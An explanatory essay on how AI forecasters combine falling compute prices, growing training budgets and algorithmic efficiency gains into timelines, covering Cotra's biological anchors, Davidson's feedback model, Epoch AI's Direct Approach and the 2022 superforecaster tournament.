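# How AI forecasters treat the falling cost of compute and the rising efficiency of algorithms

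## The trends and the arithmetic that joins them

AI developers train their models with more computation every year, and much of the recent gain in the models' abilities has come from that. Two long-running trends make this growth affordable. Chip makers sell more computation per dollar, and researchers find algorithms and training data that let a model reach a given ability with less computation. People who forecast when AI will match human workers or transform the economy rely on both trends and on how much companies will spend on a single model. Much of the data is public. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021, publishes a database of more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950, covering their computation, cost and hardware.

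Forecasters who use such data still reach dates decades apart. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled when a developer could obtain enough computation to train transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did), and gave 2050 as her median date. Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, predicted several of the quantities that Cotra had used. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, left the rest of it alone, and got a median of about 2090. Most of the difference came from two inputs. Cotra had the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, the superforecasters every 4.1. She had spending on the most expensive training run doubling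 every 2.5 years at first, while their forecasts implied 8.4. (The superforecasters did not endorse the model, and their own dates were later still.)

Forecast dates have since moved earlier, but they still differ widely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post looking back at Cotra's model, puts the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is near the early end. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That is a narrower milestone than transformative AI, so part of the spread comes from forecasting different things. The rest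 comes from disagreement about how to measure the trends, how long they will last and what they can predict.

### What the terms count

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, regardless of how long training takes, so a few chips running for months can match many chips running for weeks. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI lists in its summary of findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much.

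These totals are often estimates because developers do not always publish them. The boundary of a training run is also not always clear. For example, a company may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the computation that went into the larger one.

Price-performance is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the price-performance of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. However, it stayed nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending.

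Spending on the largest training run means the cost of the one run that produces the finished model. It excludes trial runs, which can cost more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. A forecaster who confused the two budgets would start with a figure that is off by a factor of about ten.

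The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. Epoch AI found that the cost of final training runs, counting energy and a share of the chips' purchase price, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, compares this with Epoch AI's figure for the period since 2020, which is 3.5-fold a year. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies the cost by about 80 and the faster one by about 525.

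Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given ability, through better algorithms or better data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests. Some authors prefer the term "software progress". Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" "probably a bit of a misnomer" because much of the gain may come from data.

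### Effective compute

One equation joins these quantities. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report that extended Cotra's model, states it for the largest training run:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × efficiency gain

The first two terms multiply to ordinary training compute, since the dollars cancel. The efficiency gain is a pure number, set to 1 in a base year that the forecaster picks. Davidson picks 2020 and suggests, as an illustration, that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A run that costs $500 million at a round 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. With a tenfold efficiency gain, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a developer using only 2020 methods would need ten times as much training compute to get the same result.

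Because the terms multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. If spending grows 3.5-fold in a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, training compute grows by 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2-fold. If algorithms and data also become three times as efficient, effective compute grows nearly 16-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and forecasters mostly count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In this example, effective compute grows by 0.54 + 0.17 + 0.48 = 1.19 orders of magnitude in a year. A forecaster who thinks an ability requires a certain number of orders of magnitude more effective compute can divide that number by the yearly growth to estimate the wait in years.

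Astral Codex Ten uses different inputs, taken from Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 together with projections. It multiplies 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute by 3.0-fold annual growth in efficiency to get 10.7-fold a year (the inputs are rounded). The calculation has a separate line for the length of training runs, which is easy to count twice. Epoch AI found that frontier runs had lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If "dollars spent" means the cost of chips for the hours in use, it already includes this growth, because a run twice as long costs twice as much. Run length needs its own line only if "dollars spent" means the price of buying the whole cluster.

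The equation is true by definition, but using it to forecast requires a further assumption. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train a human-level system with the ideas of 2020, and that algorithmic progress only lowers that amount. Data and training environments are not separate inputs. Efficiency gains are also harder to measure than the other terms. Chips have prices and company accounts give some evidence of spending, but researchers have to infer efficiency gains by comparing models that reached similar abilities with different amounts of compute.

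### How fast training compute is growing

According to Epoch AI's trends dashboard, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months, or grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Bengio and colleagues give the same rate for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI puts growth since 2010 slightly lower, at 4.4-fold a year, and attributes most of it to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

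Epoch AI's 90% interval for the recent growth rate, fourfold to sixfold a year, is narrow for this field but still allows very different totals. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth by nearly 7,800. The starting point can matter as much as the rate. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Both numbers fit fivefold annual growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125), so the starting dates are probably two years apart.

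Single models can depart from the trend. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. A hundredfold increase takes just under three years if compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI took GPT-5 as a sign that training runs were scaling up more slowly, but noted that companies were still building data centres. It expected growth to return to the trend, though perhaps not for long.

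### From halving times to yearly factors

Some authors report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the time in which a price or a compute requirement falls by half. If either halves every h months, there are 12/h halvings in a year. Each halving doubles what a fixed budget can achieve, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). A halving time of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8; 16 months gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7; and 30 months gives 2^0.4, or about 1.3.

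| Halving time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 | about 33,000× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.23 | about 180× |
| 30 months | 1.3× | 0.12 | 16× |

A halving time of 8 months is close to the threefold yearly gain that Bengio and colleagues cite for language models, 16 months comes from an older study of image classifiers, and 30 months lies within the range that Cotra assumed. After one year, the efficiency gains at the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about two, which a noisy measurement could easily hide, but after ten years they differ by a factor of 2,048.

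Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' diverge in the same way. Over 25 years, the price of compute falls about 1,000-fold if it halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra forecasts, but only about 70-fold if it halves every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters do. The gap in their spending forecasts adds to this difference.

The algorithmic halving time affects the forecast date more when compute grows slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that some ability requires ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than is used today. If training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the ability is about 9 years away with a halving time of 8 months and about 12 years away with one of 30 months. If spending stops growing and only chips improve, at Epoch AI's rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, the waits become 16 and 34 years. Two forecasters who disagree about algorithms can therefore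 give similar dates if they expect spending to keep growing, but dates nearly two decades apart if they expect it to stop.

### Where forecasters part

Cotra and Davidson multiply the trends together to forecast a date. They estimate how much effective compute a transformative or human-level system would take, then work out when the largest training run will reach that amount. Other forecasters accept much of that arithmetic but expect growth to slow as money, chips, electric power or the useful length of a training run reach their limits. A third group denies that the trends determine the date. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expected a new kind of method to make the calculation obsolete. Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate results, above all the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Forecasting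 AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links even that measure to the growth of compute.

Three measurement questions affect all of these views. The first is what is getting cheaper, since chips, rented computing time, tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for a model's output) and finished tasks are priced separately. The second is how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Bengio and colleagues report a range of two- to sixfold a year, while Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The third is whether efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. If they do, the terms of the equation are not independent, and a company that stops scaling up its runs would also lose part of its algorithmic progress.

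## The view that the trends can be multiplied into a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) set the pattern for forecasts that multiply the trends into a date. Cotra estimated when an AI project could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies, once in wide use, would amount to transformative AI. She finished the work in July 2020, a month after OpenAI released GPT-3, and her estimates are based on what looked likely then.

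The model treats compute as the main obstacle to progress. Epoch AI gives several reasons for this in its guide to the model. Many of the methods behind modern AI began to work well only when researchers got more computation, decades after the methods were invented. Models had also improved in a regular way as developers scaled them up. Finally, researchers can count FLOP, whereas data and ideas have no standard unit.

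Cotra starts with a probability distribution over the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projects how much computation a developer could buy in each later year, and how far better algorithms would lower the requirement. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that a developer could afford by then. This is the chance that someone could afford the computation, which is not quite the same as the chance that transformative AI exists.

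### How much compute a transformative model would need

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to the age of 32, which is about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised her median to 10²⁸ because human designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because the lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's, a game-playing system from 2019, was already enough. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm,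 and got 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She put most weight on three "neural network" anchors, which take only the size of the model from the brain and then work out how much training such a model would need:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the model being less efficiently designed. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She estimated P from how often a network uses each parameter. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought 0.1 to 10 such passes a second would be enough, since synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second and people read about four words a second. Her central value for P was 3 × 10¹⁴,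 slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The constants K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the model's size.

H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much subjective time must pass before a trainer can tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra thought the horizon for that job would be shorter, because a trainer can judge most replies before the call ends. Other abilities might need horizons of years, particularly those that natural selection shaped over generations. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty. It multiplies everything else, so going from one second to 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) makes training a billion times more expensive.

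Cotra split this range into short, medium and long horizons, each covering a factor of a thousand. At the logarithmic midpoint of the medium range, an example takes about 3 × 10⁴ subjective seconds, or nine hours. At 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, each example uses 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so her median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for this anchor corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples.

The last anchor, based on the genome, uses the same F but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes long horizons, because evolution gets little feedback on each genome.

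Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. The combined median is about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly 300 billion times the 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 guide for lay readers, Karnofsky estimated that a training run of that size would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than the world's total wealth.

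### When a developer could afford it

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. The price had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, and she thought this partly reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the earlier, faster decline had lasted much longer and survived changes in the underlying hardware, so she did not want to project the slow decade's trend over most of a century. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from designing chips for deep learning, with threefold coming from moving data more efficiently and twofold from less precise arithmetic. In the long run she allowed for new technologies such as optical computing. In her forecast, the gains level off after six orders of magnitude, which takes about 50 years at her rate.

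Hadshar quotes several of Cotra's warnings about this projection. Cotra had interviewed no hardware experts and considered it the estimate most likely to be "knowably mistaken". It seemed solid to her until about 2040 and murky after that.

She assumed that someone would pay $1 billion for the computation for a single training run by 2025. That would require costs to double about every six months, which she thought was in line with the recent pace and something companies such as Google could afford. Several companies seemed willing to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that brought in little revenue. She also suspected that the largest unpublished runs were already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's.

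For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative model. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and their market values were about ten times that. A company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, so Cotra guessed that one could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by 2040. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computation for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

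Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra's report rounds this to two years, but her best-guess model uses 2.5. Hadshar explains that growth slows after 2040 as spending approaches a ceiling, which Cotra set at 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. She based the ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which cost about 1.7% and 3.6% of a year's GDP, spread over several years. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

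For algorithms, Cotra chose a slower rate of improvement than researchers had measured. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier had halved about every 16 months. For a transformative model, she assumed it would halve every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that image classification has a simple benchmark, and large groups of researchers can work directly on reaching it with less compute. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so efficiency gains would have to carry over from other tasks. She also thought that a single halving might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

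The size of this adjustment was a matter of judgment. Hadshar estimates the adjustment made the halving times about 1.7 times as long. Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate.

She also varied the rate between anchors. If a low anchor is right, the algorithms of 2020 are already fairly efficient and have less room to improve.

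| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | about 100× |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | about 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | about 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | about 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | about 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | about 100,000× |

Epoch AI's guide gives medians up to ten times higher or lower for some anchors. At a steady rate, each anchor would reach its limit in the last column after 20 to 33 years, so later in the century only cheaper chips and higher spending would still bring the date closer.

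By a rough calculation at Cotra's rate, a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2040, so a $100 billion training run uses 2.6 × 10³⁰. By then the median requirement for the short-horizon anchor has fallen to a few times 10²⁹ FLOP or less, so a developer can afford it. The medium-horizon requirement can never fall below about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is more than ten times what $100 billion buys.

### The result

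With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the compute has about an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the same forecast as dates: a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The probability rises by 38 percentage points in the 20 years after 2030 and by 32 in the following 50. The rise slows because spending reaches its ceiling after growing quickly in the first period, algorithms approach the limit of their improvement, and the more demanding anchors are many orders of magnitude further away. Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about the near term, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could get in the way, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

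Epoch AI later projected the size of the largest training run and compared it with the same anchors. It expected about 10³²·⁴ FLOP in 2040, roughly a hundred times the figure calculated above, with an interval from 10²⁹·³ to 10³⁴·⁷. Even assuming no algorithmic progress, the projected run exceeded the medians of three of the six anchors by 2050 and of all six by 2080. This result agrees less closely with Cotra's 2050 median than it appears to, because Epoch AI expected much more computation and left out one of her three trends.

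### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She gave a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The new figures were her personal probabilities and did not come from a new run of the model.

The most important change was that a model would have to do less. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research, because the resulting systems would quickly develop better ones. A smaller model might manage this narrower job.

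It might be possible to train a transformative model with short horizons. Cotra had earlier thought that such a model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it to do so would require long horizons. She now thought that this ability could come after less efficient models had sped up AI research. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling an ordinary language model up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

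She also corrected the price of compute. Her 2020 figure was based on the V100, but the A100, released later that year, offered two to three times as much performance per dollar. Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical capacity instead of a third. These corrections raised FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). If FLOP per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency each double about every 2.5 years, their product grows tenfold in less than three years. The corrections therefore bring the date forward by less than three years, so most of the ten-year shift must have come from elsewhere.

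Some evidence pointed Cotra toward a later date. Technology shares had fallen, which made a $1 billion training run by 2025 seem less likely to her. DeepMind had also found, while working on its Chinchilla model, that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Most people took this as good news for AI progress because it showed how to get better results from the same compute. In Cotra's forecast it raised the amount of compute required, because she bases the model's size on the human brain, and a model that size would need more data than she had assumed. One commenter objected that a more efficient way to scale models should not be a reason to expect transformative AI later. Cotra's reasoning holds only if transformative AI needs a model of roughly that size.

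### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's model, spending and research continue at the projected rates regardless of what AI can already do. In Davidson's 2023 framework, AI changes those rates, because impressive systems attract investment in larger training runs and useful systems take over some of the work of designing algorithms and chips.

Astral Codex Ten explains that investment in Davidson's model grows at about its existing rate until a "wakeup" date, when the world recognises how important AI has become. After that it grows much faster, at a rate Davidson based on wartime munitions production and the semiconductor industry's fastest periods of growth. He guessed in January 2023 that the wakeup would come around 2034. A single date is a simplification, as investors are more likely to change their minds gradually.

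For the research part, Davidson estimated how much AI would speed up work it could only partly do, using an economic model in which machines replace labour in some tasks but not others. A parameter, ρ, sets how much the remaining tasks limit total output. Davidson used −0.5, a value from the parts of the economy he considered most similar. In the usual form of this model, with equally important tasks, unlimited AI labour on half of them raises total output only fourfold if human effort on the other half stays the same. If only a tenth of the tasks still need people, the limit is a hundredfold. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, when AI can do nearly all the tasks.

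Davidson illustrates the final stage with a calculation. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If later discoveries are a hundred times harder, a doubling takes 4 million. Now suppose that a company trains a human-level system over four months with 10³² FLOP of effective compute. With a tenth of that hardware, it could run about 100 million copies, each at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. The copies would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks, but Davidson estimated that the first doubling would take about a month.

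This assumes that 100 million copies can usefully work in parallel. Some research depends on training runs that take months or on chips that a factory has yet to make, and extra thinking does not necessarily speed up either. Davidson's full model includes both ρ and a penalty for parallel work. Astral Codex Ten tried different values in the interactive version and found that extreme settings of either could remove the acceleration, but that most other changes only moved the date.

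Davidson also had to estimate how much more effective compute AI would need to do all human work than to do 20% of it, weighted by economic value. His distribution ran from one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most likely values around four. People of differing ability have brains of similar size, which suggests a small gap. But GPT-3 and GPT-4 were two orders of magnitude apart, and the improvement between them seemed much smaller than the step from 20% to 100% would require.

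The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 minor ones. Davidson drew values for them at random, simulated the result many times, and got human-level AI in about 2043, nine years before the median in Cotra's original model. The effective compute of the largest training run grows about tenfold a year at first, then much faster from around 2040. AI goes from 20% to 100% of human work in about three years, and Davidson expected it to far surpass people within another year. The inputs need decades of fairly ordinary growth before the feedback becomes strong, so a forecaster can accept his account of the final years and still disagree with him about when they begin.

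### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed in 2023, keeps Cotra's overall structure but replaces the biological anchors with a scaling law. This is an equation for how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters and text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error, N the number of its parameters and D the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since human writing is not fully predictable. The gap between L and E measures how much the model's writing still differs from human writing. As the gap shrinks, a judge needs to read more text to tell the two apart.

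Epoch AI set the requirement by reasoning that AI would probably be transformative once it could write scientific papers that a human judge could not reliably distinguish from an expert's. Its staff put the necessary length at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with 80% confidence; an average paper has about 5,600. They also estimated that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell the difference. An ideal judge would therefore need about 400 tokens where a human needs about 21,000, the middle of the range. Epoch AI called the factor of 53 perhaps the most subjective number in the model, because there was little data on the performance of trained judges.

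Under the scaling law, each halving of the remaining distance to human writing takes about 90 times as much compute. This figure assumes the exponents that Epoch AI uses (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) and the best balance of parameters and training text.

Epoch AI treats the result as a rough upper limit, because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text so closely. To allow for this, it shrinks the distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. It also lowers the probability that the requirement is near 10²⁵ FLOP, because the largest training run at the time was that size and had not produced transformative AI.

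For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI starts with a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which halves the compute requirement every nine months. The rate comes from a study of image classifiers by Ege Erdil and Besiroglu, so Epoch AI multiplies it by a factor for the difference between recognising images and doing transformative work. This factor has a median of about 0.66 in the published specification, which lengthens the halving time to about 14 months. Cotra had made the same kind of correction, but Epoch AI gives it a separate distribution, which allows for faster progress on transformative models than on image classifiers. Epoch AI also caps the total improvement in algorithms at a median of about five orders of magnitude, as much as Cotra allowed for her most demanding anchor.

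In the model, spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year. At threefold a year it would reach about $130 billion in 2030, but growth slows as spending nears a limit set as a share of world output. Cotra had not expected a $100 billion run until 2040. Hardware price-performance starts at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and rises with general improvements in chip performance and with specialisation.

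The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its median was 2029, then six years away, but it also gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2084. The median was earlier than Cotra's 2052 partly because the model used faster spending growth, faster algorithmic progress and a different compute requirement. Epoch AI presented the result as an illustration of what happens if the trends continue, not as its overall view of when transformative AI would arrive.

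### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler version of the method in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted about half an order of magnitude a year from larger training runs and another half from better algorithms. He also made a looser allowance for "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as giving models tools or more time to reason, that help them use abilities they already have. He compared the expected gain with the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, argued that a jump of similar size would follow by 2027, and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by then. His argument does not rely on an estimate about brains or about how much compute human-level AI would require, but it does depend on his judgment of how much the earlier jump had achieved and what another would bring.

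### The case for the method

The main advantage of multiplying the trends is that other people can find and correct each assumption. Someone who disagrees with Cotra's date can identify whether the problem is chip prices, spending, algorithms or the compute required, change that number, and see how much the date moves. Cotra corrected her own price assumption this way. Separate inputs also let Hadshar trace most of the gap between Cotra and the superforecasters to two of them. Kokotajlo has recalled changing the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030.

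Epoch AI's record of changes to the Direct Approach shows the same benefit, because it lists mistakes that readers would have no way to find in a forecast that gave only a date. In August 2023 Epoch fixed an error that had produced extremely low requirements in a small share of simulations. In October it raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, after deciding to use the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. In January 2024 it stopped scaling the results as if transformative AI were certain to arrive by 2100.

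Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, called her model the best available basis for an estimate, though less trustworthy than established kinds of forecasting such as climate models. He thought its forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, because developers might find much more efficient methods, or combine several specialised systems without paying for one enormous training run. They could also use income from weaker systems to finance stronger ones, an effect Davidson later modelled.

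Karnofsky also described how the projected date could be too early. Money for computation does not by itself provide researchers, experiments or a way for a model to practise a difficult task a huge number of times. A developer might be able to afford 10³⁵ FLOP but have no suitable task to train a model on. None of the three projections includes that problem.

Some of the inputs are also easier to check than others. Companies publish chip prices, and within a year or two of a training run, outsiders can estimate what it cost. The amount of compute needed for transformative AI is much harder to test. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and a large run that falls short of transformative AI rules out only the lowest values. Basing the estimate on a scaling law instead of the brain gives researchers a better-measured curve, but they still have to decide which point on it counts as transformative.

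This leaves room for forecasters to adjust a model until they like the answer. Astral Codex Ten raised this concern about Davidson, whose forecast of 2043 was close to what people in the field already expected. It did not accuse him of doing this on purpose. Forecasters are naturally more likely to recheck their inputs after getting an implausible date than a plausible one. Astral Codex Ten was less suspicious of his three-year estimate for the step from 20% to 100% of human work, because there was no prevailing opinion on how long that would take.

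## The view that the trends will slow

A forecaster can accept the arithmetic of effective compute and still expect a late date if they think chips will improve more slowly and companies will stop raising their spending so fast. The fullest record of this view comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast several of the trends and argued for their numbers in writing.

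### The tournament and its three questions

The tournament had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk, including AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. The organisers divided them into teams. Members exchanged arguments in writing, and each team then summarised its discussion. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and reasoning that helped others forecast better. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

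Three of the questions bear on the trends:

- What will be the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP per second on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- How much will the compute for the largest AI experiment cost by each of those years?
- By what factor will training have become more efficient since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, by 2024 and 2030? (The test is to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.)

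Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, giving a median and four other percentiles. Hadshar turned the answers into halving and doubling times by assuming a steady rate of change between the first and last dates.

| Quantity | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
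| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

In the median forecasts, the cost of the largest experiment doubles every 8.4 years, so it grows less than ninefold over 26 years, to about $300 million in 2050. At the superforecasters' chip prices, that would buy about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only 34 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025. Training compute would grow by 29% a year, compared with about fivefold a year recently. Algorithms would contribute more to effective compute than chips and spending combined.

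### Why the numbers are only partly comparable

The wording of the price question made the superforecasters look more pessimistic than they were. The question was about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's corrected figure from 2022 allowed for large companies' discounts. This explains most of the gap between her 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar for 2025 and the superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024. In her original 2020 model, Cotra assumed about 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, so the superforecasters started from a lower price of compute than she had.

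Cotra's halving time also included the gains she expected from chips designed for deep learning, which the tournament question gave forecasters no reason to count. According to Hadshar, these gains explain the short-run difference. The long-run difference is a real disagreement, mostly about whether optical computing or another new technology will make compute much cheaper.

The two spending forecasts are closer in subject but still differ. The tournament question covered unreleased experiments, which Cotra thought were two to eight times as expensive as published ones. The superforecasters did not mention that possibility in their written arguments. Multiplying their $35 million forecast by eight gives $280 million, close to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million but less than a third of her main one. The superforecasters also had newer data. A 2018 OpenAI analysis had found that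 the compute used in the largest runs doubled every few months, and later work with more data put the doubling time at about six months.

The comparison is weakest for algorithms, because the tournament's question covered image classification until 2030, while Cotra needed a rate for transformative models until 2100. Both started from the 16-month halving time that OpenAI's researchers had measured, which Cotra lengthened to allow for general abilities. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years, or 19 months, is a mild slowdown in the trend for image classification, so it does not show that they were more optimistic than Cotra about general AI.

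### How the teams argued

Much of the disagreement about spending came from forecasters' different starting points. Those with low forecasts usually multiplied the cost of a current project by a modest factor. Those with high forecasts worked backwards, as Cotra had, from what a technology company or a state could afford. One team said its own members split this way and reported that its median was on the low side.

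Starting from current costs is a sensible defence against hype and works well for quantities that change slowly, but it fails badly when the quantity doubles every few months. If the largest run costs $10 million and the cost doubles every six months, it reaches $160 million in two years, so a forecaster who thinks tripling the current cost is a generous estimate will be too low by a factor of about five. Working backwards from budgets avoids this mistake but requires an assumption about motives, because a company that can afford a $100 billion training run may not want one. Cotra assumed that the prospect of a transformative model would be enough to motivate the spending.

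Several superforecasters doubted that spending on the largest training runs was still growing fast. One team thought these runs had cost around $10 million for several years, and noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system of 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model of 2022, had cost similar amounts. Another cited a note by the research group AI Impacts and calculated that the 2018 growth rate would lead to a $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024, more than even the largest companies' budgets. Teams also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. One suggested that researchers had been building expensive models to show off and that their employers would soon stop them.

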